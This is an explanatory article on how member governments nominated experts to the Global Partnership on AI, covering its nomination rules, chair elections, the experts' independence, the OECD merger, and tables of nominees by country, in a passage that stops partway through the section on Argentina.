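# Experts nominated by member governments to the Global Partnership on AI

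## How did a government put an expert on the Global Partnership on AI?

The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) is an initiative in which governments and outside experts work together on the responsible use of artificial intelligence. It grew out of a plan by Justin Trudeau of Canada and Emmanuel Macron of France, whose countries chaired the G7 in 2018 and 2019. Fourteen countries and the European Union launched it on 15 June 2020. The UK government's *Joint statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) lists them as Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, Mexico, New Zealand, South Korea, Singapore, Slovenia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU. By 2023 its members were 28 countries and the EU, according to IndiaAI, the Indian government's AI portal. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, hosted the secretariat,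 and members had to accept the OECD's principles on AI.

The experts, who together formed the Multistakeholder Expert Group (MEG), did the substantive work in four working groups: responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialization. According to GPAI's website, a centre in Montreal supported the first two groups and a centre in Paris supported the other two. The experts' reports carried a disclaimer that the opinions were their own, and no government had to act on them. GPAI's *Terms of Reference* (2022) ruled out work on national defence and pointed the experts toward applying AI rather than writing high-level norms for it.

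### The first rules, 2020 and 2021

In the first year governments simply picked people. According to GPAI's *Responsible Development, Use and Governance of AI Working Group Report* (2020), the 30 people in the responsible AI group in November 2020 had been either designated by the 15 founding members or recommended by UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture. They were to act "with full independence". The report mentions neither a competition nor a quota per member. Its count by country, from one person each in Australia, Italy, South Korea and Singapore to three each in France, the UK and the US, is only weak evidence against an equal allotment, because it goes by where people were based and not by which government chose them. GPAI said on an early web page that terms lasted one to two years and were renewable.

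In 2021, GPAI also began accepting experts who nominated themselves, starting with 15. GPAI's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2021) describes the procedure. Candidates sent a curriculum vitae, a form about their background, a statement of interest and, optionally, a reference letter. The two centres ran the competition, the Steering Committee (a joint committee of governments and experts) selected the experts, and the GPAI Council, made up of all member governments, approved them. By then, all experts served three-year terms. GPAI planned to have 100 to 150 experts in total, so governments still chose most of them.

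### The 2022 terms of reference

The GPAI Council approved a fuller set of rules in Tokyo on 22 November 2022. Under GPAI's new terms, a nomination went through four steps:

1. A member government put forward up to three people. They did not have to be its own nationals, or nationals of any member. Anyone else with relevant expertise could still apply directly.
2. The Steering Committee, with six government seats and six expert seats, made a recommendation. It had to look for balance between member-nominated and self-nominated experts and between stakeholder groups, and for diversity of nationality and gender.
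3. The Executive Council, the working-level meeting of all member governments, appointed the expert for three years and could reappoint the same person for further terms.
4. The expert told the Steering Committee which working group he or she wanted to join, and the committee made the assignment.

Formally, a government nominated an expert and the other governments decided whether to accept the nominee. Approval was probably easy to get, because neither body voted unless somebody objected. If somebody did, a decision required a two-thirds majority. On a full Steering Committee that meant eight of twelve votes. The six government representatives could not reach that alone, so the experts already in GPAI could in principle block a nominee they thought unsuitable.

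The post was unpaid. In 2021 GPAI estimated the work at six to eight hours a month and told experts to cover their own travel, though they could ask their country or employer for the money. These conditions favoured people whose employers treated the work as part of their job, such as professors, corporate researchers and civil servants. The unpaid time and travel would have been harder on independent consultants and small charities.

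The terms also set two limits that scaled with the size of the partnership. Let *m* be the number of members. Governments could nominate at most 3*m* experts between them, and no more than 6*m* experts of any kind could serve at once. With 29 members (28 countries and the EU), that gives

- 3 × 29 = 87 government nominees at most
- 6 × 29 = 174 experts in all

If every government nominated its full allowance of three experts, government nominees could together fill exactly half of the places. This assumes that "up to three" meant three serving at one time, which is unclear because the rule gives no period.

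The limits were tight when they came in. GPAI's *Multistakeholder Experts Group Plenary Annual Report*, which the experts prepared for the same Tokyo summit, lists about 180 people, slightly above the ceiling of 174. India is listed beside 13 of the names. A year later, GPAI's *Multistakeholder Expert Group Annual Report* (2023) put the total at 150, well below the ceiling. Governments could fill at most 87 places under the new allowance, so at least 63 of the 150 experts got their places some other way. They did not necessarily all come in by the open competition, because three-year terms from 2021 were still running and some of those people may have been government choices from before the limit of three existed.

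### Electing the chairs

A government could nominate an expert but could not make that person a chair. Under GPAI's 2022 terms, all the experts elected the MEG chair each year by majority vote, and the same person could be re-elected twice. Candidates had to come from science, industry, civil society, trade unions or international organisations. That list omits the public sector, which the terms elsewhere include as a source of experts, so a serving official could sit in the MEG but not lead it. The MEG chair also co-chaired the Steering Committee that recommended new experts.

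Each working group elected its own co-chairs by simple majority, and any expert in the group could stand. The term was again one year, and co-chairs could be re-elected twice, or more often if nobody else was willing to serve. Officials were not barred from the role.

Members of the responsible AI group almost certainly did not elect its first two co-chairs, because GPAI introduced them on 7 July 2020 and the group first met on 31 July, according to the timeline in GPAI's report of that year. Later elections were not always contested. Inma Martínez, who describes herself in GPAI's 2023 report as a member-nominated expert, kept the MEG chair that year by acclamation.

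### Did the experts really act as individuals?

Under both the 2021 rules and the 2022 terms, experts took part as individuals and did not represent any country or organisation. Yet several worked for governments. GPAI's 2022 list includes people from the Israeli Ministry of Justice, the Chancellery of the Prime Minister of Poland, the Belgian federal civil service, Mexico's Ministry of Communications and Transport, and Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a state regulator.

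Government officials could serve as experts under the terms, which invited experts from the public sector. But their presence makes it harder to accept that experts served in a personal capacity. An official who handles AI policy for a ministry will not easily take a different view in a working group, and doing so could harm their career. A tenured professor is much freer to disagree with the ministry, even if it nominated them both.

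Two facts limit the worry about experts' independence. Few of them were officials. GPAI counted 6% of its 150 experts as coming from government institutions in 2023, or about nine people. Also, under the 2022 terms, a government could not recall an expert it had nominated. Only the Executive Council could remove an expert, for a conflict of interest or for acting against GPAI's shared values. But an expert who wanted to stay after three years again needed the support of the governments on the Executive Council, and a nominee who had embarrassed the government at home might reasonably have expected less help. None of this proves that any expert took instructions. The phrase "as individuals" is best read as describing whose opinions the reports contained, and is much weaker evidence that the people who wrote them were independent.

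### Why the country beside a name proves little

GPAI's lists usually give a name, an employer and a country in brackets. That country may often be the one that nominated the person, but the lists contain too many exceptions to assume so.

GPAI's 2022 list gives "Sweden / France" for Virginia Dignum, an AI researcher at Umeå University in Sweden. She had belonged to the responsible AI group since 2020, when only founding members could designate experts. Sweden was not a founding member, so it cannot have put her there. France could have, and the double entry makes it the likeliest nominator, but the entry doesn't show which country is her workplace and which nominated her. A reader who saw only the first country, or who looked up her university, would wrongly credit Sweden.

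The entry for Paul Suetens, of the Belgian university KU Leuven, is clearer because it is the only one in the list that includes the word "nominee". It reads "Belgium / European Union nominee", which evidently means that he worked in Belgium and the European Union nominated him.

The country column in the list has at least two meanings. For some experts, it cannot be the workplace and may well be the nominator. Peter-Paul Verbeek is listed at the University of Twente, which is in the Netherlands, but his country is given as Denmark. Two Oxford academics and one from Eindhoven have "EU" after their names, years after the UK voted to leave it. Other experts are listed under Ghana, Sri Lanka or Taiwan. None of the three is a GPAI member even now, so the label cannot be the nominator in those cases.

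The country listed beside an expert's name suggests which government nominated them, but confirming it takes an announcement from a government, an employer or the expert. For example, the 2022 list has Spain beside the name of Manuel Cebrian, who led a research group at a Max Planck institute in Germany. That could be his nationality or the government that chose him. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Manuel Cebrian appointed to "Future of Work" working group* reports that the Spanish government nominated him. The listed country is even less reliable as evidence because self-nominated experts also have one, though no government chose them.

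### The merger with the OECD, and the rules now

The arrangement for hosting GPAI's secretariat at the OECD was due to end in December 2023, and members failed to agree on a new one. They extended it by six months and asked a working group of 18 members to find a permanent solution. According to a June concept note (GPAI, 2024), the options were to move the secretariat out of the OECD or to merge with the OECD's own AI work under the GPAI name. The members chose the merger, which the OECD (2024) announced at a summit in New Delhi on 3 and 4 July 2024, with 44 countries taking part.

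Under the concept note, the MEG and ONE AI, the OECD's existing network of AI experts, became a single community. Members nominate experts on a rolling basis, and the OECD secretariat can invite others to fill gaps in expertise, region or gender. The note does not limit each member to three experts, cap the total number or set a maximum length of service. It also has no route for self-nomination, so an outsider now needs either a nominating body or an invitation.

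The OECD (2024) set out more detailed rules in the terms it issued for ONE AI in July 2024, just after the merger, and still posts on its website. A member country can nominate up to two experts as members of each expert group. The OECD's network had six groups at the time of the merger, so a country could fill up to twelve seats, compared with three experts in all under the 2022 terms. Business, trade unions, civil society and the internet's technical community also nominate people through their advisory bodies at the OECD. The group's co-chairs then decide whether to invite a nominee. Participants are unpaid and serve for one year at a time.

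Governments now have more control over their nominees under these terms. Each year, national delegations can recommend that the OECD renew or replace an expert. An expert who changes jobs must tell the body that nominated them, which can then propose a replacement. Experts no longer elect the co-chairs of their groups; the OECD secretariat selects them after consulting member countries and some of the experts.

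At a meeting in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, chaired by Singapore and South Korea, the partnership welcomed Malta and Saudi Arabia, which brought it to 46 countries and the EU (GPAI, 2026). The OECD's *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* puts the expert community at over 500 people, or more than ten per member, compared with the old limit of six. (The OECD's *About the Centres of the GPAI Expert Community*, on the support centres in Montreal, Paris and now Tokyo, gives a lower figure of "240+".) A country that wants to join must pay €20,000 a year, accept the OECD's recommendation on AI, have a record of promoting responsible AI, and show that it can nominate experts who know the subject.

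## Whom did the founding members choose?

In November 2020 Canada had eight experts on GPAI, two in each working group. The responsible AI group had Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who founded the Mila research institute in Montreal, and Catherine Régis, a law professor at the Université de Montréal. GPAI's *Data Governance Working Group Report* (2020) lists Kim McGrail and Carole Piovesan. McGrail is a professor of public health at the University of British Columbia and, according to the Government of Canada's *Advisory committee member biographies*, scientific director of Population Data BC. Piovesan is managing partner of INQ Law, which specialises in privacy and data.

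The two Canadians in GPAI's *Future of Work Working Group Report* (2020) are John Hepburn, head of the research and training organisation Mitacs, and Sean Hinton, founder of SkyHive, whose software maps workers' skills. GPAI's *Innovation & Commercialization Working Groupe Report* (2020) adds Jean-François Gagné, chief executive of the Montreal company Element AI, and Foteini Agrafioti, chief science officer of the Royal Bank of Canada. Bengio and Gagné each co-chaired their working group.

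The Canadian government named only one of the eight, Bengio, when it launched GPAI in June 2020. Its announcement, which Mila republished as *The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence officially launched*, promised "several Canadian experts". The news service Science|Business called Bengio the "star recruit" and reported that the full list of experts was still being finalised. An agreement made public the same day also allowed the government of Quebec to recommend experts. Bengio, Régis and Gagné all worked in Montreal, but the announcement does not identify anyone as Quebec's choice.

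There is separate confirmation for Hinton in the OECD's speaker profile *Sean Hinton*, which records that the Government of Canada invited him in 2020 to join GPAI and "represent Canada". His company, SkyHive, used the same phrase in *Sean Hinton Selected for the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* (2021). The phrase is hard to reconcile with the rule that experts took part as individuals. For the other six, the only evidence is the lists. They are fairly good evidence in Canada's case, because all six worked there and, at least for the responsible AI group, only founding members and UNESCO could nominate experts in 2020.

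Ottawa seems to have picked largely from people it knew, as several of the eight already advised the federal government. Schwartz (2019) reported in *Element AI’s Yoshua Bengio and RBC’s Foteini Agrafioti to co-chair government panel* that the two would lead a 15-member panel on growing Canada's AI sector ethically. According to Best Lawyers' *Carole Piovesan*, the innovation minister appointed Piovesan to an earlier role in 2018.

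### Canada after 2020

All eight were still GPAI experts in late 2022. GPAI's list for that year adds a ninth, Marzyeh Ghassemi of the University of Toronto, in the responsible AI group, and places McGrail in both that group and the data governance group. Régis took over the chair from Bengio in January 2022 for a term running to 2024, according to Mila's *Catherine Régis coprésidera les travaux du Groupe de travail sur l'IA responsable* (2022), while Bengio continued to lead a project on drug discovery.

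A year later, Canada's three experts were Régis, McGrail and a newcomer, Alexandre Shee, an executive at the data-labelling company Sama. Bengio was no longer among them, and Canada had nobody in the innovation group. Shee, a lawyer who was about to become co-chair of the future of work group, told a parliamentary committee that Canada should pass its proposed AI law, but that the bill failed to address how companies collect and annotate data, the part of the industry Sama works in.

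The limit of three nominees per government, adopted in November 2022, may have caused the fall in Canada's nominees. The timing fits, and Canada ended up with exactly three. Other founding members' lists also shrank between 2022 and 2023. Italy's went from seven names to two, Mexico's from eight to two and the UK's from eight to three. Of the 30 people in the original responsible AI group, 29 were still members in 2022 and only nine in 2023, so Bengio left along with most of the original group.

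But the limit cannot fully explain GPAI's 2023 list, in which Japan still has eight names and France, India and the United States have seven each. Some of those people may have nominated themselves, which the limit did not restrict, and others may have had time left on three-year terms. Expiring terms could also explain many of the departures, since anyone who joined in mid-2020 had served three years by mid-2023. The most likely explanation is that the terms ran out and the limit then stopped the Canadian government from renewing more than three people, but no source confirms this. The lists also do not show whether Bengio wanted to stay.

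### The other fourteen founding members

The table gives the experts linked to each of the other founders in 2020, with their employers or main posts at the time. The names all come from GPAI's lists, not from government announcements. The 2020 responsible AI list doesn't give countries, so the experts in that column are matched to countries using the 2022 list, except for Roger Taylor, who had left by then and is matched by his employer.

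| Member | Responsible AI | Data governance | Future of work | Innovation and commercialization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Genevieve Bell (Australian National University) | Paul Dalby (Australian Institute of Machine Learning) | Elanor Huntington (Australian National University) | Toby Walsh (University of New South Wales) |
| France | Raja Chatila (Sorbonne University); David Sadek (Thales); probably Virginia Dignum (Umeå University) | Nicolas Miailhe (The Future Society); Bertrand Monthubert (Occitanie Data) | Laurence Devillers (Paris-Sorbonne); Yann Ferguson (Toulouse Institute of Technology) | Fawzi Nashashibi (Inria); Françoise Soulié-Fogelman (Hub France IA) |
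| Germany | Joanna Bryson (Hertie School); Matthias Spielkamp (AlgorithmWatch) | Josef Drexl (Max Planck Institute); Iris Plöger (Federation of German Industries) | Wilhelm Bauer (Fraunhofer IAO); Matthias Peissner (Fraunhofer IAO); Oliver Suchy (German Trade Union Confederation) | Ingo Hoffmann (AI.Hamburg); Andreas Liebl (UnternehmerTUM) |
| India | Partha Pratim Chakrabarti (IIT Kharagpur); Rajeev Sangal (IIIT Hyderabad) | V. Kamakoti (IIT Madras); P. J. Narayanan (IIIT Hyderabad) | Uday B. Desai (IIT Hyderabad); Ajay Shah (National Institute of Public Finance and Policy) | Hemant Darbari (Centre for Development of Advanced Computing); Umakant Soni (AI Foundry) |
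| Italy | Dino Pedreschi (Pisa) | Carlo Casonato (Trento); Oreste Pollicino (Bocconi) | Michela Milano (Bologna); Lorenzo Rosasco (Genoa) | Barbara Caputo (Polytechnic of Turin); Riccardo Sabatini (Orionis Biosciences) |
| Japan | Toshiya Jitsuzumi (Chuo University); Osamu Sudo (Chuo University) | Takashi Kai (Hitachi); Hiroshi Mano (Data Trading Alliance) | Arisa Ema (University of Tokyo); Yuko Harayama (RIKEN) | Hiroshi Maruyama (Preferred Networks); Junichi Tsujii (National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology) |
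| South Korea | Alice Oh (KAIST) | None | SeongWon Park (National Assembly Futures Institute) | Kyunghoon Kim (Korea Information Society Development Institute); Myungsoon Park (SK Telecom) |
| Mexico | Christian Lemaître León (Metropolitan Autonomous University); Wanda Muñoz (SEHLAC Mexico) | Alejandro Pisanty (National Autonomous University); Paola Villarreal (National Council for Science and Technology) | Rodrigo Castañeda Miranda (formerly of the industry chamber CANACINTRA); Paola Ricaurte (Tecnológico de Monterrey) | Salma Jalife (Ministry of Communications and Transport); Luis Octavio Solís Sánchez (Autonomous University of Zacatecas) |
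| New Zealand | Kate Hannah (Auckland); Alistair Knott (Otago) | Te Taka Keegan (Waikato) | Olivia Erdelyi (Canterbury) | Emma Naji (AI Forum NZ) |
| Singapore | V K Rajah (Advisory Council on the Ethical Use of AI and Data) | Shameek Kundu (Standard Chartered); Yeong Zee Kin (Infocomm Media Development Authority) | KingWang Poon (Singapore University of Technology and Design); Lay Lim Teo (Accenture) | Laurence Liew (AI Singapore); Tan Geok Leng (AIDA Technologies) |
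| Slovenia | Ivan Bratko (Ljubljana); Luka Omladič (Institute of Applied Ethics) | Maja Bogataj Jančič (Intellectual Property Institute); Matija Damjan (Ljubljana) | Lilijana Šprah (Academy of Sciences and Arts); Petra Weingerl (Maribor) | Marko Grobelnik (Jožef Stefan Institute); Blaž Zupan (Ljubljana) |
| United Kingdom | Pushmeet Kohli (DeepMind); Roger Taylor (Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation) | Neil Lawrence (Cambridge); Jeni Tennison (Open Data Institute) | Mark Graham (Oxford); Anne-Marie Imafidon (Stemettes) | Tabitha Goldstaub (CognitionX) |
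| United States | Jack Clark (OpenAI); Dyan Gibbens (Trumbull Unmanned); Francesca Rossi (IBM) | Jeremy Achin (DataRobot); Dewey Murdick (Center for Security and Emerging Technology) | Susan Lund (McKinsey); Marianne Wanamaker (Tennessee) | Robert Atkinson (Information Technology and Innovation Foundation); Daniela Rus (MIT) |
| European Union | Marta Kwiatkowska (Oxford); Vincent C. Müller (Eindhoven) | Christiane Wendehorst (Vienna) | Carl Benedikt Frey (Oxford) | Pekka Ala-Pietilä (EU High-Level Expert Group on AI); Ségolène Martin (Kantify) |

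Lund and Erdelyi, both entered here under future of work, are listed in *An introduction to the Global Partnership on AI’s work on the future*, which the group's co-chairs, Harayama and Bauer, wrote earlier in 2020. Neither is on the main list in the November report, though Erdelyi was still in one of the sub-groups then. Lund may have left. No list gives her country, so her place under the United States is an inference.

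Each government got roughly two places per group, as Canada's list suggests. Of the 56 combinations of member and group in the table, 38 have exactly two names, 14 have one, three have three and one has none. India, Japan, Mexico and Slovenia, like Canada, had two experts in every group, so Slovenia, with about two million people, had as many as India. Most of the gaps are among members that sent fewer people overall. Australia had one expert in each group, and South Korea had none in data governance.

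This looks like an unwritten allowance of up to two experts per group, or eight per member. The additions and exceptions fit fairly well. Soulié-Fogelman and Gagné's earlier *An introduction to the Global Partnership on AI’s work on Innovation* lists 28 experts in the innovation group, with Jalife as the only Mexican. The November report adds one person, Solís Sánchez, which gave Mexico two. Germany's third expert in the future of work group, Peissner, worked at Bauer's institute and helped him coordinate the group. France has a third expert in responsible AI only if Dignum is counted, and Dignum's listed country is ambiguous. The three Americans in that group are harder to explain, although the United States had eight experts in all if Lund is excluded. If the allowance was real, the 2022 limit reduced it from about eight nominees per government to three.

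### What kinds of people they were

According to the lists, the four groups had 113 members: 30 in responsible AI, 27 each in data governance and future of work (counting Lund and Erdelyi), and 29 in innovation. GPAI's stated totals differ slightly, apparently because the reports treated observers, who attended without a vote, inconsistently. The lists mark "UNESCO" beside two experts in data governance and two in innovation, who came from South Africa, Ghana and Sri Lanka. UNESCO probably recommended two more in responsible AI: Julie Owono of the campaign group Internet Sans Frontières, whom the 2022 list marks "UNESCO", and Carolina Aguerre, who was based in Argentina, which was not then a GPAI member. The fifteen founders probably chose the other 107.

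Only the responsible AI group published a detailed breakdown of its members. According to GPAI, 40% of the 30 members were women and 63% were academics. Another 17% worked in the private sector, 13% for non-profits and 7% in the public sector. More members came from the social sciences and humanities (16) than from technical fields (14). Five were based in Argentina, India or Mexico, and the co-chairs wanted more people from poorer countries.

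Some governments chose a much larger share of their experts from universities than that average. All four Australians worked at universities or research institutes, as did six of the seven Italians. Five of India's eight experts came from its institutes of technology, two came from other public institutes, and one, Soni, was an entrepreneur. Such lists are strong on research but include few people who build AI products or are affected by them.

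By contrast, five of the nine American experts worked for companies: Clark at OpenAI, Rossi at IBM, Achin at the AI software firm DataRobot, Gibbens at the drone firm Trumbull Unmanned, and Lund at the consultancy McKinsey. Murdick came from a Georgetown University think tank on security and technology, and Atkinson from a think tank that usually sides with the technology industry. Only Rus and Wanamaker were conventional academics. The Trump administration had opposed GPAI until May 2020, and Science|Business reported that it had feared rigid rules would slow AI development. That fear could explain why it chose so many people from industry, though nothing shows that it did.

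The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued at least some of the US invitations. The only confirmed one went to the roboticist Howie Choset, who is not in the table. Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute announced that the office had invited him as "one of a handful of U.S. experts". Choset joined the responsible AI group but is not on its November 2020 list of 30 members. He may have joined later, or worked only in the group's pandemic subgroup, which had a co-chair from outside the main group.

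By 2022 the US names included Palmer Luckey, founder of the weapons maker Anduril, in the future of work group. GPAI's new terms ruled out work on national defence but did not bar people from the defence industry. Clark was still listed, now at Anthropic. By 2023 he and Luckey were gone, and Rossi was the only one of the original nine left. Stuart Russell of Berkeley, Vilas Dhar of the McGovern Foundation and Amir Banifatemi of AI Commons, all observers in 2020, had become full experts with the United States beside their names. OpenAI was represented again, by Sarah Shoker in the data governance group. Since any of these people could have applied directly, the change is poor evidence of a new US policy.

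Germany came closest to representing both employers and workers. Plöger worked for the main industry lobby, and Suchy ran the department on digital workplaces at the trade union confederation. They sat in different groups within the partnership, however, so they did not work on the same reports. Suchy was the only person from a trade union on any of the four lists, even though one of the partnership's groups covered the future of work. Germany's list also included Spielkamp, from a watchdog group that investigates automated decisions. France had a trade unionist by 2022, Nicolas Blanc, who was still there after Suchy left.

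Mexico, Singapore and the UK relied more on people in or close to government. Jalife was an undersecretary in Mexico's communications ministry, and Villarreal worked for its national science council. Two years later, GPAI listed Villarreal under the United States, at the technology company Snap. If Mexico chose her in 2020, her listed country changed with her job. Singapore had an official from its media and technology regulator, the head of the national AI programme's work with industry, and a member of the government's advisory council on AI ethics. In the UK, Taylor came from the government's data ethics centre and Goldstaub chaired the government's AI Council.

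The EU chose people in Oxford, Eindhoven and Vienna, a Brussels entrepreneur and a Finnish executive. The "EU" label beside the two Oxford names probably shows who nominated them. If so, the EU chose two people who worked in a country that had just left it. It also drew on its own advisers, including the Finnish executive, Ala-Pietilä, who chaired the European Commission's expert group on AI. Both co-chairs of GPAI's innovation group, Gagné and Soulié-Fogelman, had been members of that expert group too, but neither was listed under the EU, so they reached GPAI through other governments.

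## Whom did the members that joined later choose?

Fourteen more countries joined GPAI before it merged with the OECD. Brazil, the Netherlands, Poland and Spain joined on 4 December 2020, according to the Government of Poland's *Poland joins the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence*. Argentina, Senegal, Serbia and Türkiye joined at the Tokyo summit on 22 November 2022, according to IGF (2022), a session report from the UN's Internet Governance Forum.

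The six that joined in between are harder to date. Israel joined at the Paris summit on 11 November 2021. Al-Monitor's *Israel joins international artificial intelligence group* (2021) reported that GPAI accepted four other countries that day and rejected four more. But the OECD's *The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI)*, which gives the membership just before Tokyo, lists six new members: Belgium, Czechia, Denmark, Ireland, Israel and Sweden. Either Al-Monitor missed one, or one country joined separately. If one joined separately, it probably did so after the Paris summit, because the Government of Canada's *Minister Champagne attends the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Paris Summit* (2021) still counts 18 countries and the EU as members, the same 19 as a year earlier.

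There is little outside evidence of who nominated whom. The Polish announcement names Robert Kroplewski, a lawyer who was the digital affairs minister's plenipotentiary for the information society, and Bogumił Kamiński, a professor at the Warsaw School of Economics. It calls them "the experts representing Poland", although under the rules they took part as individuals, and does not explain how the government picked them. Spain's nominees included Manuel Cebrian and probably Inma Martínez, who is listed as a member-nominated expert with Spain beside her name.

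GPAI's reports from November 2021 fill part of the gap. The report on the future of work states that every member had nominated one or two experts to the group, and GPAI's *Innovation and Commercialization Working Group Report* (2021) states the same about its own group. The Netherlands had only one name in each, Rina Joosten in the first and Lucas Noldus in the second, so its government almost certainly nominated both.

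The statement also supports the limit of two experts per group that the founders' lists suggested. GPAI's *Responsible AI Working Group Report* (2021) puts Italy beside the name of Francesca Rossi of IBM, whereas the 2022 list places her under the United States. If Italy nominated her in 2020, one exception to the limit disappears, because neither country had more than two experts in that group.

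### European members and Türkiye

The table combines GPAI's lists from 2021, 2022 and 2023, and the last column gives the number of names in each year. The table leaves out Paul Suetens, a Belgian whom the EU nominated.

| Member (year joined) | Experts, with employer and years on the lists | Names in 2021, 2022, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands (2020) | Emile Aarts, Tilburg University (2021–23); Rina Joosten, Seedlink Technologies (2021–23); Lucas Noldus, Noldus Information Technology (2021–23); Nozha Boujemaa, IKEA (2022) | 3, 4, 3 |
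| Poland (2020) | Bogumił Kamiński, Warsaw School of Economics (2021–23); Robert Kroplewski, Polish government (2021–23); Aleksandra Przegalińska, Kozminski University (2021–23); Borys Stokalski, VersaBox and RETHINK (2021–23); Jan Filip Staniłko, VIGO System (2021); Przemysław Biecek, Warsaw University of Technology (2022–23); Katarzyna Nosalska, Chancellery of the Prime Minister (2022–23) | 5, 6, 6 |
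| Spain (2020) | Sergio Álvarez Teleña, SciTheWorld (2021–23); Ricardo Baeza-Yates, Pompeu Fabra and Northeastern universities (2021–23); Manuel Cebrian, Max Planck (2021–23); Asunción Gómez, Technical University of Madrid (2021–23); Miguel Luengo-Oroz, United Nations (2021–23); Inma Martínez, independent (2021–23); Joaquín Quiñonero, Facebook, then LinkedIn (2021–23); Lucía Velasco, Spanish government, then European University Institute (2021–23); Ulises Cortés, Barcelona Supercomputing Center (2022–23) | 8, 9, 9 |
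| Belgium (2021) | Nathanael Ackerman, AI4Belgium and federal civil service (2022–23); Rob Heyman, Vrije Universiteit Brussel (2022–23); Tom Lenaerts, Université Libre de Bruxelles (2023) | 0, 2, 3 |
| Czechia (2021) | Alžběta Krausová, Institute of State and Law (2022–23); Radim Polčák, Masaryk University (2022–23); Marek Havrda, GoodAI (2023) | 0, 2, 3 |
| Denmark (2021) | Johan Moesgaard Andersen, Danish Metal-Workers Union (2022–23); Mikael Jensen, D-Seal (2022–23); Inese Podgaiska, Association of Nordic Engineers (2022–23); Peter-Paul Verbeek, University of Twente (2022) | 0, 4, 3 |
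| Ireland (2021) | Edward McDonnell, CeADAR (2022–23); Aditya Mohan, National Standards Authority (2022–23); Susan Leavy, University College Dublin (2023) | 0, 2, 3 |
| Sweden (2021) | Daniel Gillblad, AI Sweden (2022–23); Jenny Grensman, Swedish Association of Graduate Engineers (2022–23); Virginia Dignum, Umeå University (under Sweden alone in 2023) | 0, 2, 3 |
| Serbia (2022) | Stefan Badža, Office of the Prime Minister (2023); Dubravko Ćulibrk, Institute for Artificial Intelligence (2023); Sandro Radovanović, University of Belgrade (2023) | 0, 0, 3 |
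| Türkiye (2022) | Mehmet Haklidir, TÜBİTAK BİLGEM (2023); Suleyman Serdar Kozat, Bilkent University (2023); Zümrüt Müftüoğlu, Yildiz Technical University (2023); Metin Sezgin, Koç University (2023) | 0, 0, 4 |

Seven of these ten members had exactly three people listed in 2023, the most a government could nominate under the rules adopted the year before. Belgium, Czechia and Ireland had gone up from two, and Denmark had come down from four. The pattern is unlikely to be a coincidence, which makes it more likely that, at least for these countries, people were listed under the country that nominated them.

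Dignum's entry fits this reading. GPAI listed her country as "Sweden / EU" in 2021, "Sweden / France" in 2022 and just "Sweden" in 2023. The 2021 listing makes it about as plausible that the EU first nominated her as that France did, and the 2023 listing suggests that Sweden had made her its third nominee by then. Türkiye had four experts, one more than the limit, so at least one of them probably got in some other way. Haklidir and Müftüoğlu had already attended as observers in 2021, a year before Türkiye joined.

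Spain had the longest national list in 2023, with nine names, followed by Japan with eight. It had begun with two people in each group, and Cortés then joined the data governance group as a third. Several of the nine made their careers outside Spain or in international organisations. Two held elected posts in GPAI in 2023, Martínez as chair of the whole expert group and Velasco as co-chair of the group on the future of work. Velasco was chief of staff to Spain's secretary of state for digitalisation and AI when she first appeared on the lists, and she kept her place after leaving that job.

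Spain kept nine experts and Poland six, despite the limit of three, probably because their terms were still running. Their first experts took their seats after the two countries joined in December 2020, so three-year terms would have lasted until about the end of 2023 or later. Of the 16 experts whom the Netherlands, Poland and Spain had in November 2021, 15 were still there two years later. By contrast, most of the original responsible AI group, which started in mid-2020, had left by 2023. This suggests that GPAI applied the new limit only when a seat came up for renewal.

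Poland relied heavily on officials. Kroplewski sat in two groups at once, and Nosalska directed the information society department in the prime minister's chancellery. Kroplewski also did research for GPAI, writing with Stokalski and Kamiński the classification of AI systems that the future of work group used to sort its examples. Serbia chose Badža, who ran a special projects team in the prime minister's office, and Belgium's Ackerman was a federal civil servant. Including two Israelis and one Senegalese, the later members had seven officials on the 2023 list. If GPAI also classified these seven as officials, they made up most of the nine or so it counted that year.

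Denmark and Sweden increased the number of trade unionists among the experts. In 2021, the future of work group had one trade unionist, Oliver Suchy of Germany, among its 34 experts. A year later, Andersen, from a metalworkers' union, and Grensman, from an engineers' union, had joined that group. Podgaiska, whose association brings together engineers' unions across the Nordic countries, was in the responsible AI group. Unions still supplied only 2% of all GPAI experts in 2023.

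Ireland, Sweden and Serbia each chose someone from their national AI centre. McDonnell directed CeADAR, Gillblad was a director at AI Sweden, and Ćulibrk ran Serbia's AI institute and sat in two groups. People in these jobs know which companies and researchers are active in a small country, which is useful in a partnership devoted to applied projects. But national centres usually depend partly on government money, so there is the same doubt about their staff's independence as about that of officials.

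### Brazil, Argentina, Senegal and Israel

Brazil had eight experts in 2021, two in each group. At least five worked at institutes that develop technology, often with industry: Marley Vellasco at Tecgraf, Allan Feitosa at Eldorado, Alexandre Reeberg de Mello at SENAI, Laercio Aniceto Silva at CERTI and Norberto Ferreira at the telecommunications centre CPQD. The others were Cesar Alberto Penz of a federal technical institute in Santa Catarina, Anderson Soares of an AI research centre, and Tiago Figueiredo Vieira of the Federal University of Alagoas.

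Only Silva and Ferreira were still serving in 2023, so most of Brazil's experts, unlike Spain's, left in less than three years. The replacements included Márcio da Silva Arantes, another SENAI researcher, and Ivan Reinaldo Meneghini of a federal institute in Minas Gerais. Juliana Sakai of Transparência Brasil, which monitors public bodies, was the only Brazilian expert from a campaigning organisation.

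The science ministry (MCTI) has since taken a visible part in GPAI. IIA-LNCC, the AI institute of Brazil's national computing laboratory, worked with the ministry in two of the groups in 2024, according to the institute's page *GPAI*. That August, MCTI's *Minister invited to the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence meeting in Belgrade* (2024) announced plans for a larger Brazilian role in 2025. The institute and the ministry then organised the first GPAI innovation workshop in Latin America, according to IIA-LNCC's *Rio de Janeiro hosted the GPAI Innovation Workshop 2026* (2026).

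Argentina had two experts in 2023. Fernando Schapachnik taught computer science at the University of Buenos Aires and joined the future of work group. Franco Alcaraz headed AI at INVAP, a state-owned technology company, and was in the innovation group. GPAI mentions security and defence in its entry for him.

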